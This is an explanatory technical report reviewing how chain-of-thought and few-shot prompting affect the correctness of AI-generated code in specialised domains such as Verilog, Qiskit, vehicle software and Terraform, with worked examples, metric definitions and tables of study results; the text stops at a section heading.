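# Chain-of-thought and few-shot prompting for reliable code in specialised technical domains

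## What the two prompting methods are and how errors in specialised code are measured

Chain-of-thought prompting and few-shot prompting are two ways of writing a prompt, the text a user gives a large language model. Such a model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few solved examples before the task. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user gets the model to write reasoning steps before its answer, either by telling it to or by showing it examples that contain such steps. Neither method changes the model, so anyone who can type a request can try them.

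Programmers use language models for everyday code and for specialised work such as circuit designs in the hardware language Verilog, quantum programs, configuration files for cloud services, and control programs for industrial machines. Researchers disagree about what makes the output reliable in these fields. Some credit reasoning steps and worked examples. Others credit looking up documentation and running automatic checks on the code. A third group holds that reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length unprompted, no longer need chain-of-thought or few-shot prompts. Comparing these views requires fairly exact definitions of the methods and the errors, and some of the standard measures are easy to misread.

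### The prompting methods on one example

A register is a circuit element that stores a value. At each tick of a clock signal, it copies its input to its output, then holds that output until the next tick. Many registers have a reset input that sets the stored value to zero. An asynchronous reset does this without waiting for the clock. Suppose an engineer wants Verilog code for an 8-bit register with an asynchronous reset.

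With zero-shot prompting, the engineer gives the model that request and no solved examples. A typical faulty answer looks like this:

```verilog
module reg8 (input clk, input reset, input [7:0] d,
             output reg [7:0] q);
  always @(posedge clk)
    if (reset) q <= 8'b0;
    else       q <= d;
endmodule
```

The brackets after the @ sign hold the sensitivity list, which names the events that make the block run. The only event here is a rising clock edge (`posedge clk`), so the reset takes effect only at those moments. This makes it synchronous, although the engineer asked for an asynchronous reset. The correct line is `always @(posedge clk or posedge reset)`, and the rest of the module can stay the same. If the clock rises at 10 and 20 nanoseconds and the reset goes high at 12, the correct register clears at 12 and the faulty one at 20. If the reset drops again at 17, the faulty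 register never clears.

Few-shot prompting puts solved tasks before the request. *VeriInteresting* (Collini, Hennessee and colleagues, 2026), a study of 18 language models writing Verilog, used a fixed set of three solved examples. One was a clocked register with an asynchronous reset that acts when its signal is low. An example like this has the reset in its sensitivity list, in a line something like `always @(posedge clk or negedge rst_n)`. A model can copy this pattern, but it can also copy the line exactly when the task needs a different one. The line suits a reset that acts on a falling signal and is wrong for the register described earlier in this section.

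With chain-of-thought prompting, the model first writes out the reasoning behind the code. Useful steps would be that the circuit stores a value, so it needs a clocked block; that the reset is asynchronous, so it must act between clock edges; and that a block runs only on the events in its sensitivity list, so the reset belongs there. Each step follows from the request or from a basic rule of Verilog, and a model that reaches the last one should avoid the faulty line. Collini and colleagues print a prompt, produced by automatic search, which says that an asynchronous reset belongs in the list and a synchronous one must stay out. Models apparently make both mistakes.

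The two methods overlap. A prompt can elicit reasoning steps with an instruction alone (zero-shot chain-of-thought) or with solved examples that show their reasoning (few-shot chain-of-thought). Structured chain-of-thought is a variant for programming in which the model writes its steps as program structures (sequence, branch, loop) before it writes the code.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, distinguished zero-shot prompts, which contain only an instruction, from one-shot prompts, which include one example, and few-shot prompts, which typically include 10 to 100. In all three, the model's weights, the numbers set by training, stayed fixed. Few-shot prompting worked poorly on problems that take several steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues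 (January 2022) proposed adding the working, or chain of thought, between the input and output of each example. Eight such examples took PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to the best score then known on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The gains appeared only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more; smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than with plain examples. The gain vanished when the reasoning came after the answer, which is why the definition asks for steps before the answer. Four months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, got much of the same effect without examples by adding the sentence "Let's think step by step".

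Kojima and colleagues tried every combination on one model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, with two sets of arithmetic problems:

| Prompt | MultiArith, correct | GSM8K, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Few-shot (8 examples) | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Few-shot chain-of-thought (8 examples) | 93.0% | 48.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the reasoning steps, and the examples added a smaller amount. But an arithmetic word problem contains nearly every fact needed to solve it. Kojima and colleagues found no gain from the added sentence on commonsense questions, which depend more on background knowledge, as specialised code often does.

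### What makes code specialised

This report calls code specialised when its language or library is scarce in training data or when strict domain rules govern it. OpenAI built its early code model Codex from 159 gigabytes of Python gathered from 54 million public repositories (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*). There is no comparable public supply of Verilog, a hardware description language, because companies keep most hardware designs secret. Private software is also scarce in training data, and *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) lists private codebases and proprietary programming interfaces among the settings where models are more likely to make things up.

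Specialised domains are also defined by strict rules. The parts of a circuit all operate at the same time, so a Verilog module must get both its timing and its logic right. Collini and colleagues point out that a plausible module can simulate correctly in isolation but still violate timing constraints or contain a race condition, where the result depends on which signal arrives first. Engineers may discover these faults only late in verification, or in the finished chip.

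Some libraries also change so fast that the training data, even where plentiful, describes a version that nobody should still be using. Qiskit, IBM's library for quantum programs, is a good case. For years the usual way to run a quantum circuit was a function named `execute`. IBM removed it in version 1.0, and in its migration guide IBM sets the old code beside the new:

```python
# Old
from qiskit import execute
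job = execute(circuit, backend)

# New
from qiskit import transpile
new_circuit = transpile(circuit, backend)
job = backend.run(new_circuit)
```

In version 2.0, IBM removed the classes, functions and modules that it had marked as outdated during the 1.x releases, and IBM's *Qiskit SDK 2.5 release notes* cover releases up to 2.5.2. The old `execute` call still appears, however. In Purdue University's spring course *Applied Quantum Computing III* (2026), the recitation slides correct `execute` in the course's own lecture notes, along with joining two circuits with a plus sign, which also no longer works.

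Reasoning steps do not help much with this error. A model asked to run a circuit might reason that it has to choose a backend, prepare the circuit for that backend and submit the job, and that `execute` does all of this in one call. The reasoning is sound, and the program ran correctly before version 1.0. But the model lacks a fact about the version on the user's machine, and nothing in the request points to it. A model whose training data includes enough newer Qiskit code may recall the change. Otherwise, further reasoning relies on the same outdated knowledge. One worked example in the new style would supply the fact, though only for that function. Retrieval, which finds the relevant documentation and adds it to the prompt, would also supply it, as would execution feedback, which runs the code and returns the error message to the model.

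The model therefore had the information it needed for the register but did not combine it, whereas it lacked a fact it needed for the Qiskit call.

### Hallucination and failure

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, define a code hallucination as an explicit conflict in meaning between the generated code and an established fact. They sort hallucinations by where that fact comes from:

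- Conflict with the request, 39.60% of the hallucinations they found. The code does something other than what the user asked, as when the user specifies a fixed return value of "SUCCESS" and the program returns "OK".
- Conflict with the code itself, 25.50%. The program uses a variable that it never defined, contains statements that have no effect, or mixes calls from two similar libraries.
- Conflict with real-world knowledge, 34.90%. Most of these concern libraries or the surrounding project, and the call to `execute` under a current Qiskit is one. Invented dependencies belong here too: packages, functions or parameters that the model names but that do not exist.

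This definition of hallucination excludes syntax errors and logic errors. Liu and colleagues give the example of a task that defines a number sequence and states that its second term, tri(1), is 3. One program sets that term to 1, which counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the request. Another sets it to 3 but crashes when it reads a list element it has not yet computed. Liu and colleagues treat this as faulty reasoning because nothing in the program contradicts the stated facts.

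The faulty register is hard to classify. The engineer wrote "asynchronous" and the module is synchronous, which looks like a plain conflict with the request. But one could equally argue that the model retained the word and made a mistake translating it into a sensitivity list, which would be a logic error. Gao and colleagues call this difficulty an open problem for the whole field. Liu and colleagues handled it by restricting the term to immediate, obvious conflicts and having two people label each program. The labellers agreed well (Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.76 to 0.96), but a team using a different definition could well get different totals.

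Hallucinating and failing are separate things, and the labelled data show by how much. Liu and colleagues took 3,120 programs in Python and Java, which five models had written for two public sets of tasks, and recorded for each program whether it hallucinated and whether it was in error:

| | Hallucination | No hallucination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 1,063 (34.07%) | 899 (28.81%) | 1,962 (62.88%) |
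| No error | 71 (2.28%) | 1,087 (34.84%) | 1,158 (37.12%) |
| Total | 1,134 (36.35%) | 1,986 (63.65%) | 3,120 |

Only about 6% of the programs with a hallucination were correct, compared with roughly 55% of the rest. The 71 correct programs with hallucinations include some with pointless but harmless statements. The 899 failed programs without hallucinations matter more for judging prompts. They made up 46% of all failures, and a prompt that only removed hallucinations would not fix them. A study that reports fewer hallucinations therefore hasn't shown that more of the code works.

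These shares come from general Python and Java tasks and older models, and there is no reason to expect the same numbers for Verilog or Qiskit. Liu and colleagues traced 26.24% of the hallucinating programs at least partly to domain knowledge missing from the prompt, including facts newer than the model's training data. That share is probably larger in specialised code.

### Pass@k

Most studies of generated code report a figure called pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k generated programs passes all tests. The obvious way to measure it is to generate k programs per task and see whether any passes, but the result varies a lot from one measurement to the next. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number n of programs for each task, count the number c that pass, and compute

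pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The denominator is the number of possible selections of k programs from the n available. The numerator is the number of selections that consist only of failures. Their ratio is the chance that a random selection contains no working program, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of at least one. The reported score is the average over all tasks.

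Suppose a model writes the register 20 times and gets it right 5 times. Then n = 20 and c = 5:

- pass@1 = 1 − 15/20 = 25%
- pass@5 = 1 − 3,003/15,504 ≈ 80.6%
- pass@10 = 1 − 3,003/184,756 ≈ 98.4%

A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − 0.25)^10, would give 94.4% for pass@10. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased.

So a model that gets the register wrong three times out of four has a pass@10 of about 98%. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle, someone who already knows the tests, pick the best of k programs. An engineer with a complete set of tests is in roughly that position and can discard the failures automatically. Without tests, the engineer has ten modules and no way to tell which are right, so pass@1 is the relevant number. Collini and colleagues generated 20 programs per task, and on one of their two Verilog benchmarks, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B with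 the plain prompt scored 41.1% at pass@1 and 80.1% at pass@10.

Pass@1 also doesn't show whether a model fails consistently on some tasks or intermittently on all of them. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model that solves every task on 10 tries out of 20. At pass@10, the first still scores 50%, while the second scores practically 100%. Users can learn which tasks to trust the first model with. The second is as likely to fail as to succeed on any attempt, but it would work very well with an automatic test to pick out the correct answers.

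Results also depend on temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness enters the choice of each next word. For one Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because more varied attempts make at least one success more likely. Tuning a system for a high k therefore also makes its output less consistent.

The usual test for Verilog runs the generated circuit in a simulator on a limited set of inputs and compares its outputs with those of a reference design. If a simulation raises the reset at 8 nanoseconds, the clock rises at 10 and the check comes at 11, the faulty register has cleared by then and passes. Formal equivalence checking, which the other benchmark used by Collini and colleagues relies on, is meant to catch such errors by proving that the circuit matches the reference for all input states. It needs a trusted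 reference design, which an engineer starting from scratch does not have.

### The rate of invented packages

Pass@k lumps all failures together, so researchers who study invented packages count them separately. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, use two versions of the rate:

- per benchmark: (invented package names) / (all package names generated)
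- per prompt: the same fraction for each prompt separately, then the average over all prompts

The two rates can differ widely. If one prompt yields a single package name, which is invented, and another yields nine names, all real, the first rate is 1/10, or 10%. The second is the average of 100% and 0%, or 50%. Any comparison between studies must first establish which rate each study used.

A name counts as invented if it is missing from a list of real ones, and errors often come from that list. Earlier studies checked names against the language's public registry, such as PyPI for Python. But modules like `os`, `math` and `json` belong to Python's standard library and appear in no registry, so these studies counted them as invented. Djire and colleagues added the standard-library names to a registry snapshot from March 2026 and found that the older method had overstated the rate of invented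 names for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points.

The rate has three further limits for specialised code. First, a prompt that produces no package names scores zero in the per-prompt rate, so a method can look safe just because the model recommends fewer packages. Djire and colleagues therefore also score whether the recommended packages are relevant to the task. Second, attackers sometimes register a name that models tend to invent and publish harmful code under it, and the rate then counts the package as real. Third, the rate covers only packages. A program that begins with `from qiskit import execute` scores zero because `qiskit` exists, even if the installed version has no `execute` function. The same fraction would work for functions and parameters if the list of real ones came from the version the user has installed.

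### Three senses of output drift

Output drift is unwanted change in what a model produces. The term covers three kinds of change, and a prompt that reduces one may have no effect on the others or make them worse.

Drift between runs means that the same model, given the same prompt twice, writes different programs, such as one with an asynchronous register and one with a synchronous register. Greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next word, largely removes this drift, and Liu and colleagues used it for that reason. Stable output can still be wrong every time. Djire and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that invented package names often recur when a model repeats a task. Attackers can therefore predict which name to register.

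Collini and colleagues use the phrase "specification drift" for the risk that, within a single answer, code moves away from what the user asked for because the model rewrites the request, or reasons about it at length, before writing Verilog. Each added step can introduce an unfounded assumption. For example, a model might restate the register request as "the reset clears the output on the next clock edge" and then write a module that follows the restatement instead of the original request. Chain-of-thought prompting can therefore cause a reset error as well as catch one.

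Drift over time comes from changes in models and libraries. When a provider replaces a model with a newer one, the same prompt can produce different code. A library update can also break code that has not changed. For example, a program that calls Qiskit's `execute` function stops working once Qiskit 1.0 is installed. Detecting this drift requires repeating the same tests later and recording the exact version of the model and every library each time.

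## The case for reasoning steps and worked examples

According to the first of the three views, a better prompt is often enough. In this view, a model has usually learned most of what a program requires, and it fails because a bare request leaves too much unspecified. The user can supply the missing details in the prompt, without training the model, indexing documentation or running a compiler. This matters in specialised fields, where the code may depend on a vehicle, a game engine or a private codebase and may be impractical to run and test.

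Examples and reasoning steps help in different ways. An example shows the model the format of the answer, the conventions of the field and the names in the interface. In the car industry's standard catalogue of vehicle signals, the name for a low level of windscreen-washer fluid is `Vehicle.Body.Windshield.Front.WasherFluid.IsLevelLow`. Reasoning alone can't produce that string, but a model that sees it in a solved example can copy it. Reasoning steps help with the order of decisions. A language model writes a program from the first line to the last and cannot go back to change a line, so an early line can commit it to a design before it has dealt with the hard part of the task. If the model writes a plan first, it works out the hard part in words and can then write code that follows the plan.

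### Structured chain-of-thought and self-planning

Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting did little for code at first. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Code Generation*, tested it on HumanEval, OpenAI's set of 164 short Python problems. It raised ChatGPT's pass@1 only from 52.47% with plain worked examples to 53.29%. They blamed the form of the steps, because plain sentences lose the structure that a program needs. In one of their examples, the program must find the largest sum of any inner list in a list of lists and divide it by a number K. The plain steps are to go through the outer list, set a sum to zero, go through the inner list, add each element to the sum, and then update the result to the larger of itself and the sum. The steps don't show which loop the update belongs to. For the lists [5, −3] and [1] with K = 1, the program correctly returns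 2 if the update is in the outer loop, but returns 5 if it is in the inner loop and 1 if it comes after both.

A structured plan removes the doubt:

```
Input:  lists (a list of lists of numbers), K (a number)
Output: result (a number)
1: set result to a very low number
2: for each list in lists:
3:     set total to 0
4:     for each element in list:
5:         add element to total
6:     set result to the larger of result and total
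7: return result divided by K
```

Li and colleagues got such plans from the model in two stages. The first prompt contains three example tasks with handwritten plans, followed by the new task. It includes an instruction to write a plan that begins with the inputs and outputs and uses only sequences, branches and loops. The second prompt contains three examples of task, plan and code, followed by the new task, the model's plan for it, and an instruction to check that plan for errors before coding.

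That warning is sensible, since one of the paper's examples has a plan that does not match its code. The task is to find the first repeated character in a string. The handwritten plan returns the first character that occurs more than once, while the code returns the character whose second occurrence comes earliest. For "abba", the plan gives "a" and the code gives "b". A structured plan makes the steps unambiguous, but it can't resolve an ambiguity in the request.

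*Self-planning Code Generation with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), by a team that included members of the same Peking University group, also used two stages. Its plans are short numbered lists of subtasks, each starting with a verb ("check if a number is prime"), with no implementation detail. One task was to find the n-th number that is both prime and a Fibonacci number. When the model wrote the code directly, it copied the first five answers from the sample tests, then computed Fibonacci numbers without checking whether they were prime. When it worked from a four-step plan, it wrote a separate function to test for primes and called it.

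The two methods gave nearly the same results on HumanEval, each with a different OpenAI model:

| Prompt | ChatGPT, pass@1 (Li and colleagues) | code-davinci-002, pass@1 (Jiang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 49.73% | 48.1% |
| Few-shot | 52.47% | 52.6% |
| Few-shot chain-of-thought | 53.29% | 53.9% |
| Structured chain-of-thought | 60.64% | |
| Self-planning | | 60.3% |

The improvement of 13.79% that Li and colleagues report in their abstract is relative to ordinary chain-of-thought. In percentage points it is 7.35.

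Some of that gain may come from sampling. Li and colleagues ran the baseline prompts at a temperature of 0.8. For their own method, they generated the plans at 0.8 but the code at 0, and low temperatures favour pass@1. With code-davinci-002, they got 40.20% from a zero-shot prompt and 49.82% from a structured one. Jiang and colleagues got 48.1% from the same model at temperature 0 with no plan. Other details of the two set-ups may differ, but the choice of settings seems to have mattered almost as much as the prompt. The structure itself still helped. When Li and colleagues kept the inputs and outputs but replaced the loops and branches with ordinary sentences, ChatGPT dropped from 60.64% to 55.67%.

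Self-planning looks weaker under stricter testing. On a version of HumanEval with more than 100 extra tests per task, it scored 46.2%, compared with 37.2% for direct generation and 45.5% for ordinary chain-of-thought. It kept most of its lead over direct generation but lost nearly all of its lead over chain-of-thought.

The most useful result for specialised code is that accuracy depends on where the plan comes from. Jiang and colleagues derived plans from the correct solutions and gave them to code-davinci-002, which then reached 74.4%. Such plans leak part of the answer, so nobody could match this figure in practice, but it shows how much the plan's content matters. A smaller OpenAI model, the 13-billion-parameter code-cushman-001, solved 34.0% of the tasks directly, 30.1% when it planned for itself and 44.9% when it followed plans by code-davinci-002.

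Both methods are now dated, as are most of the models in those tests. Later tests confirm that good plans help, but show that the gain shrinks as models improve. In *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested self-planning and structured chain-of-thought on six models and six sets of Python tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini wrote the plans for every model. GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from an average of 46.48% to about 55% with either method. GPT-5 rose from 59.84% to 61.08% with self-planning and 60.05% with structured chain-of-thought. Simply telling the models to think step by step lowered the average of all six.

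Averages hide a split that matters more for specialised code. Of the six sets, MHPP consists of hard algorithmic problems, and BigCodeBench tests whether a model can combine calls to many different libraries. Structured plans had opposite effects on the two (all figures pass@1):

| Model | MHPP, zero-shot | MHPP, structured | BigCodeBench, zero-shot | BigCodeBench, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
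| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 8.57% | 38.10% | 18.24% | 16.89% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 47.62% | 57.14% | 29.73% | 22.97% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 45.24% | 56.19% | 31.76% | 22.30% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 51.43% | 62.86% | 31.76% | 25.68% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 23.81% | 50.95% | 16.22% | 22.97% |
| GPT-5 | 57.14% | 65.71% | 29.05% | 24.32% |

Every model improved on the algorithmic problems, but five of the six did worse on the library problems. One likely reason is that a plan made of sequences, branches and loops doesn't specify which library functions to call. Code for Qiskit or a vehicle interface depends on choosing the right ones.

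The quality of the plan also matters in these later tests. Jin and colleagues found that, with the same template, plans from GPT-5-Mini beat those from a 7-billion-parameter model by 7.5% in pass@1, and that poor plans could be worse than no plan. In *You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code*, Silva and Perera (2026) had a model revise its own plan without outside feedback. A planning phase improved on direct generation by 15.31%, and two rounds of revision cut the standard deviation of pass@1 from 5.41 to 2.70. But according to *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), earlier studies found that better plans do not always come with better code.

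### The size of the effect on general code

The researchers who proposed these methods compared them with a few baselines of their own choosing. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*. They took 221 Python functions from real GitHub projects and wrote 32 prompts for each, one for every combination of five techniques: input-output examples, chain-of-thought, a persona ("a software developer who follows best coding practices"), the function's signature, and a list of available packages. Each of three models answered every prompt three times.

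The study's "few-shot" prompt contained no solved code, only two input-output pairs described in words, and its chain-of-thought prompt was an instruction to think step by step. GPT-4o's pass@1 was lowest with chain-of-thought alone (47.1%) and highest with the function signature and input-output pairs (57.5%), compared with 47.5% for the zero-shot prompt. Across the three models, only the signature and the pairs had a statistically significant effect on correctness, though the pairs had no significant effect for Mistral's model. Combining all five techniques gave worse results than using only the signature and pairs.

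The two techniques that worked both give the model information about the interface. A signature gives the function's name and parameters, and input-output pairs imply the types. Chain-of-thought adds no facts and had no measurable effect here, perhaps because the models needed information they did not have. They solved close to 90% of the functions that needed only Python's standard library, but between 31% and 41% of those that relied on other code in the same class, which they could not see.

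Even these modest gains are unstable. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, repeated part of the experiment with GPT-4o on 195 of the tasks:

| Prompt | Khojah and colleagues, same 195 tasks | Rudyk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 47.7% | 42.3% |
| Input-output pairs | 51.6% | 43.6% |
| Chain-of-thought | 47.2% | 41.0% |

The advantage of the pairs fell from 3.9 points to 1.3. The same model with the same type of prompt also scored 5 to 8 points lower in the second experiment, which is more than the pairs gained in either experiment. One richer prompt did better. Given two correct worked explanations and two deliberately scrambled ones, GPT-4o solved 89 to 91 of the 195 tasks, compared with 81 to 84 with the zero-shot prompt.

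*Prompting Matters* (Yuen, Pangas and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts on 99 Python classes, whose methods have to work together. GPT-4o's code passed 57.8% of the tests with the zero-shot prompt, 82.1% with the few-shot prompt and 84.8% with chain-of-thought. The number of classes without any failure rose from 21 to 38 with either technique, and to 40 with both.

But Yuen and colleagues made the zero-shot prompt by removing parameter descriptions, sample inputs and outputs, and implementation hints from the original tasks. The few-shot prompt put these back and added a solved class. For the chain-of-thought prompt, two of the researchers wrote out by hand how to implement every method in every class, so GPT-4o did not have to produce any reasoning itself. The 27-point gain therefore mainly measures the value of a fuller specification. That is useful to people who write prompts, but it is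 weak evidence on whether a model benefits from its own reasoning.

The errors that Yuen and colleagues classified in a sample of 1,095 failures fit this reading. Missing imports fell from 13% of failures with the zero-shot prompt to 3% with chain-of-thought, and wrongly named attributes fell from 17% to 1%. Mistakes in the procedure, such as dividing by n where the task needs n − 1, rose from 14% of failures to 35%. The detailed prompts removed most errors caused by missing information, so flawed procedures made up a larger share of the remaining failures.

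### Examples and interfaces in specialised domains

If prompts help mainly by supplying information, they should help most where the model lacks it. In *On the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Domain-Specific Code Generation*, Gu, Hu and colleagues (2023) studied three Go libraries for web services and three C++ libraries for games. They gave ChatGPT only the signatures of 200 functions and examined the code it wrote. It got 32 right. Another 52 misused the library's functions and 79 left out necessary calls, so about two-thirds of the 200 were wrong because of how ChatGPT used the library. The remaining 37 did something else entirely.

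DomCoder makes the model reason through library calls. Suppose the function is `HandleGetRequest` and its parameter belongs to the Go web library Gin. The first step names a call, `gin.Context.Query`, and its purpose, getting the request parameter. The model then writes the matching line, `param := c.Query("param")`, and the process repeats for the next call until the function is complete. A small separate model, trained on functions that use these libraries, suggests each call and its purpose. In a simpler version, this model predicts all the calls at once and places them in a comment above the function.

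Gu and colleagues scored the generated code by its textual similarity to reference answers, without running it. They used BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, and CodeBLEU, which also compares syntax and data flow. Running the code would have meant writing hundreds of tests and setting up every library and platform, and in a trial none of 200 functions written by ChatGPT passed.

By these measures both versions usually helped, but reasoning call by call was not clearly better than the simple list. With StarCoder, an open model for code, the simple list scored higher on all six libraries. With Meta's CodeLlama, the stepwise version had the higher CodeBLEU on four of the six. Gu and colleagues suggest that the stepwise version bases its recommendations only on the earlier calls and ignores the code written so far. Ordinary few-shot prompting, with ten random functions that use the same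 library, changed StarCoder's CodeBLEU by between −1.0 and +3.0 points.

The study included one check that didn't rely on similarity. Three developers at Tencent judged 30 functions that used one of the company's internal libraries. CodeLlama wrote 6 correct functions alone and 18 with the list of predicted calls. This is the study's best evidence that the list helps in practice, but the prompts in that test contained no chain of thought.

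Worked examples do better in a study of cars. A software-defined vehicle is one whose functions depend mostly on software, which reads sensors and moves parts through a standard set of named signals. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Software Defined Vehicle Code Generation*, wrote a long prompt that describes the programming platform, lists 745 interface entries and includes 22 solved problems, some of them with reasoning. Senior automotive developers wrote reference solutions for 51 tasks. The researchers tested three versions of the prompt, and CodeBLEU, which here runs from 0 to 1, rose with each addition:

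| Prompt | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini-high |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.284 | 0.253 |
| Platform description and interface list | 0.340 | 0.299 |
| The same with solved examples | 0.491 | 0.487 |

Nguyen and colleagues also gave Gemini single parts of the prompt. The interface list alone scored 0.264, slightly below no prompt at all, and the solved examples alone scored 0.429. This is good evidence for the claim about idiom, because a complete example shows how a program starts, subscribes to a signal and shuts down, which a list of names does not. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, still gained a lot from examples. It could not have worked out this platform's names and conventions by reasoning.

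The similarity scores do not show that the code worked. Models without the long prompt often failed to produce anything that ran, so the researchers made small adjustments to get valid code before scoring it. The scores can also miss the most important error. For example, the signal `IsLevelLow` is true when the washer fluid is low, so a program that warns the driver `if not level_low` does the opposite of one that warns `if level_low`, though they differ by only one word. The prompt also mixed examples with and without reasoning, so the results don't show the effect of each kind separately.

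Prompts can also structure the information the model receives. *BODHI* (2026), a method for writing formal specifications of operating-system kernels, does this with an approach inspired by structured chain-of-thought. Its prompt places 15 categories of domain knowledge between the solved examples and the task, including how to translate preconditions and field access.

### Reasoning steps for quantum programs

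The best single result for reasoning steps in specialised code comes from quantum computing. Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM-based Quantum Code Generation with Multi-Agent Optimization and Quantum Error Correction*, started from StarCoder2, an open code model, and trained it further on recent Qiskit code from GitHub. They then compared ways of prompting it on Qiskit HumanEval, a set of Qiskit tasks modelled on HumanEval. Unlike the two studies of libraries and vehicles, this one measured whether the code was correct:

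| System | Correct on Qiskit HumanEval |
|---|---|
| StarCoder2-7B | 17.9% |
| Fine-tuned | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuned, with retrieval | 33.8% |
| Fine-tuned, with chain-of-thought | 41.4% |
| IBM's fine-tuned Granite, 20 billion parameters | 46.5% |

Chain-of-thought prompting brought a 7-billion-parameter model to within about five points of a model nearly three times its size. Retrieval, which added current Qiskit documentation and algorithm guides to the prompt, helped about half as much.

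Campbell and colleagues also counted how many programs were syntactically valid, whether or not they did the right thing. The figures were close, at 45.7% with retrieval and 46.4% with chain-of-thought. Of the valid programs, about 74% were correct with retrieval and about 89% with chain-of-thought, so the two methods differed almost entirely in how often valid code did the right thing.

Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method that appears in the researchers' own tests, illustrates such an error of meaning. It repeats a step that makes the right answer more likely to appear, and the number of repetitions has to be right. With eight items to search, two repetitions find the marked item about 95% of the time and three find it only about 33% of the time. A program with three repetitions is still valid and runs without errors. Documentation for individual Qiskit functions would not reveal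 this mistake, but a reasoning step that works out the number of repetitions would. This is the strongest argument for the first view, because looking up facts can make a program run but doesn't settle what the program should do.

The size of the gain is less certain than the table suggests. Campbell and colleagues also built a harder set of tests, on which the fine-tuned model scored 28%. The body of their paper reports that chain-of-thought added 32% and structured chain-of-thought 40%, but the abstract gives the gain as "up to 50%". They don't say whether these are percentage points or relative changes. Percentage points seem more likely, because they report higher accuracy on this set than on Qiskit HumanEval, and a relative gain of 32% would give only 37%, below the 41.4% there. They also name a StarCoder model with 3 billion parameters as the main one for their experiments, while the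 Qiskit HumanEval results are for one with 7 billion. Only the Qiskit HumanEval figures can be compared with other work.

A more serious objection is that StarCoder2 did not write its own reasoning. Campbell and colleagues wrote the reasoning for the first five prompts by hand, using tasks from their own test set. GPT-4o then wrote the reasoning for every later task, with those five as examples, and StarCoder2 turned the finished steps into code. So the experiment does not show that a small model reasons better when prompted to. It may only show that a small model does better when a much larger one supplies the steps of the algorithm. The earlier result from Jiang and colleagues supports this reading, since their 13-billion-parameter model gained 11 points with a stronger model's plans and lost 4 with its own.

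Someone who favours reasoning prompts could accept this and still defend the method. Rudyk and colleagues give October 2023 as the end of GPT-4o's training data, and IBM released Qiskit 1.0 in February 2024. GPT-4o could therefore have learned Grover's algorithm well and still write Qiskit code that no longer runs. StarCoder2, fine-tuned on newer code, was stronger on current Qiskit and weaker on the algorithms. A plan in words from GPT-4o can give StarCoder2 the algorithm without the outdated calls, so the two models might do better together than either would alone. A company that must run its coding model on its own machines could cheaply improve the results with a few pages of reasoning from a larger model.

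That defence is plausible but untested. Testing it would take two more rows in the table, one for StarCoder2 following its own reasoning and one for GPT-4o writing the Qiskit code directly. If GPT-4o alone scored above 41.4%, the small model would be adding only a risk of translation errors. Campbell and colleagues note that some of the errors came from incorrect reasoning in the prompts, which the small model turned into valid but wrong code.

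Reasoning also left the larger problem, invalid code, unsolved. With chain-of-thought, 53.6% of the programs were still invalid, and better program logic alone cannot fix those. When the researchers returned error messages to the model, most of the remaining errors were wrong imports and outdated calls, such as the call to `execute`. Three rounds of this repair raised accuracy on the study's own tests only from 28% to 34%, though later Qiskit systems have gained much more from retrieval and execution feedback.

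## The case for retrieval, compilers and tests instead

Terraform, a tool from the company HashiCorp, sets up cloud services from text files. Each file lists the resources an engineer wants, such as servers and databases, and a plug-in known as a provider fixes the settings that each kind of resource accepts. Suppose an engineer wants a cluster of MSK, Amazon's message-streaming service, with monitoring by a tool named Prometheus. A model might write this inside the cluster's definition:

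```hcl
broker_node_group_info {
  prometheus {
    jmx_exporter { enabled_in_broker = true }
  }
}
```

Terraform rejects these lines because the provider accepts a `prometheus` block only inside an `open_monitoring` block. It was reasonable for the model to put it in the block that describes the broker nodes, the machines that handle the messages, because the monitoring covers those nodes. But the provider's developers arranged the blocks differently, and the request doesn't include that arrangement. A model can get this right only if it learned the provider's rules in training or has them in its prompt.

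People who trust retrieval and automatic checks more than prompts argue that most failures of specialised code come from a missing fact, as when a model uses Qiskit's outdated `execute` call. Documentation can supply that fact when reasoning cannot, and a compiler or a test can at least show that the code is wrong.

### Facts that reasoning can and cannot recover

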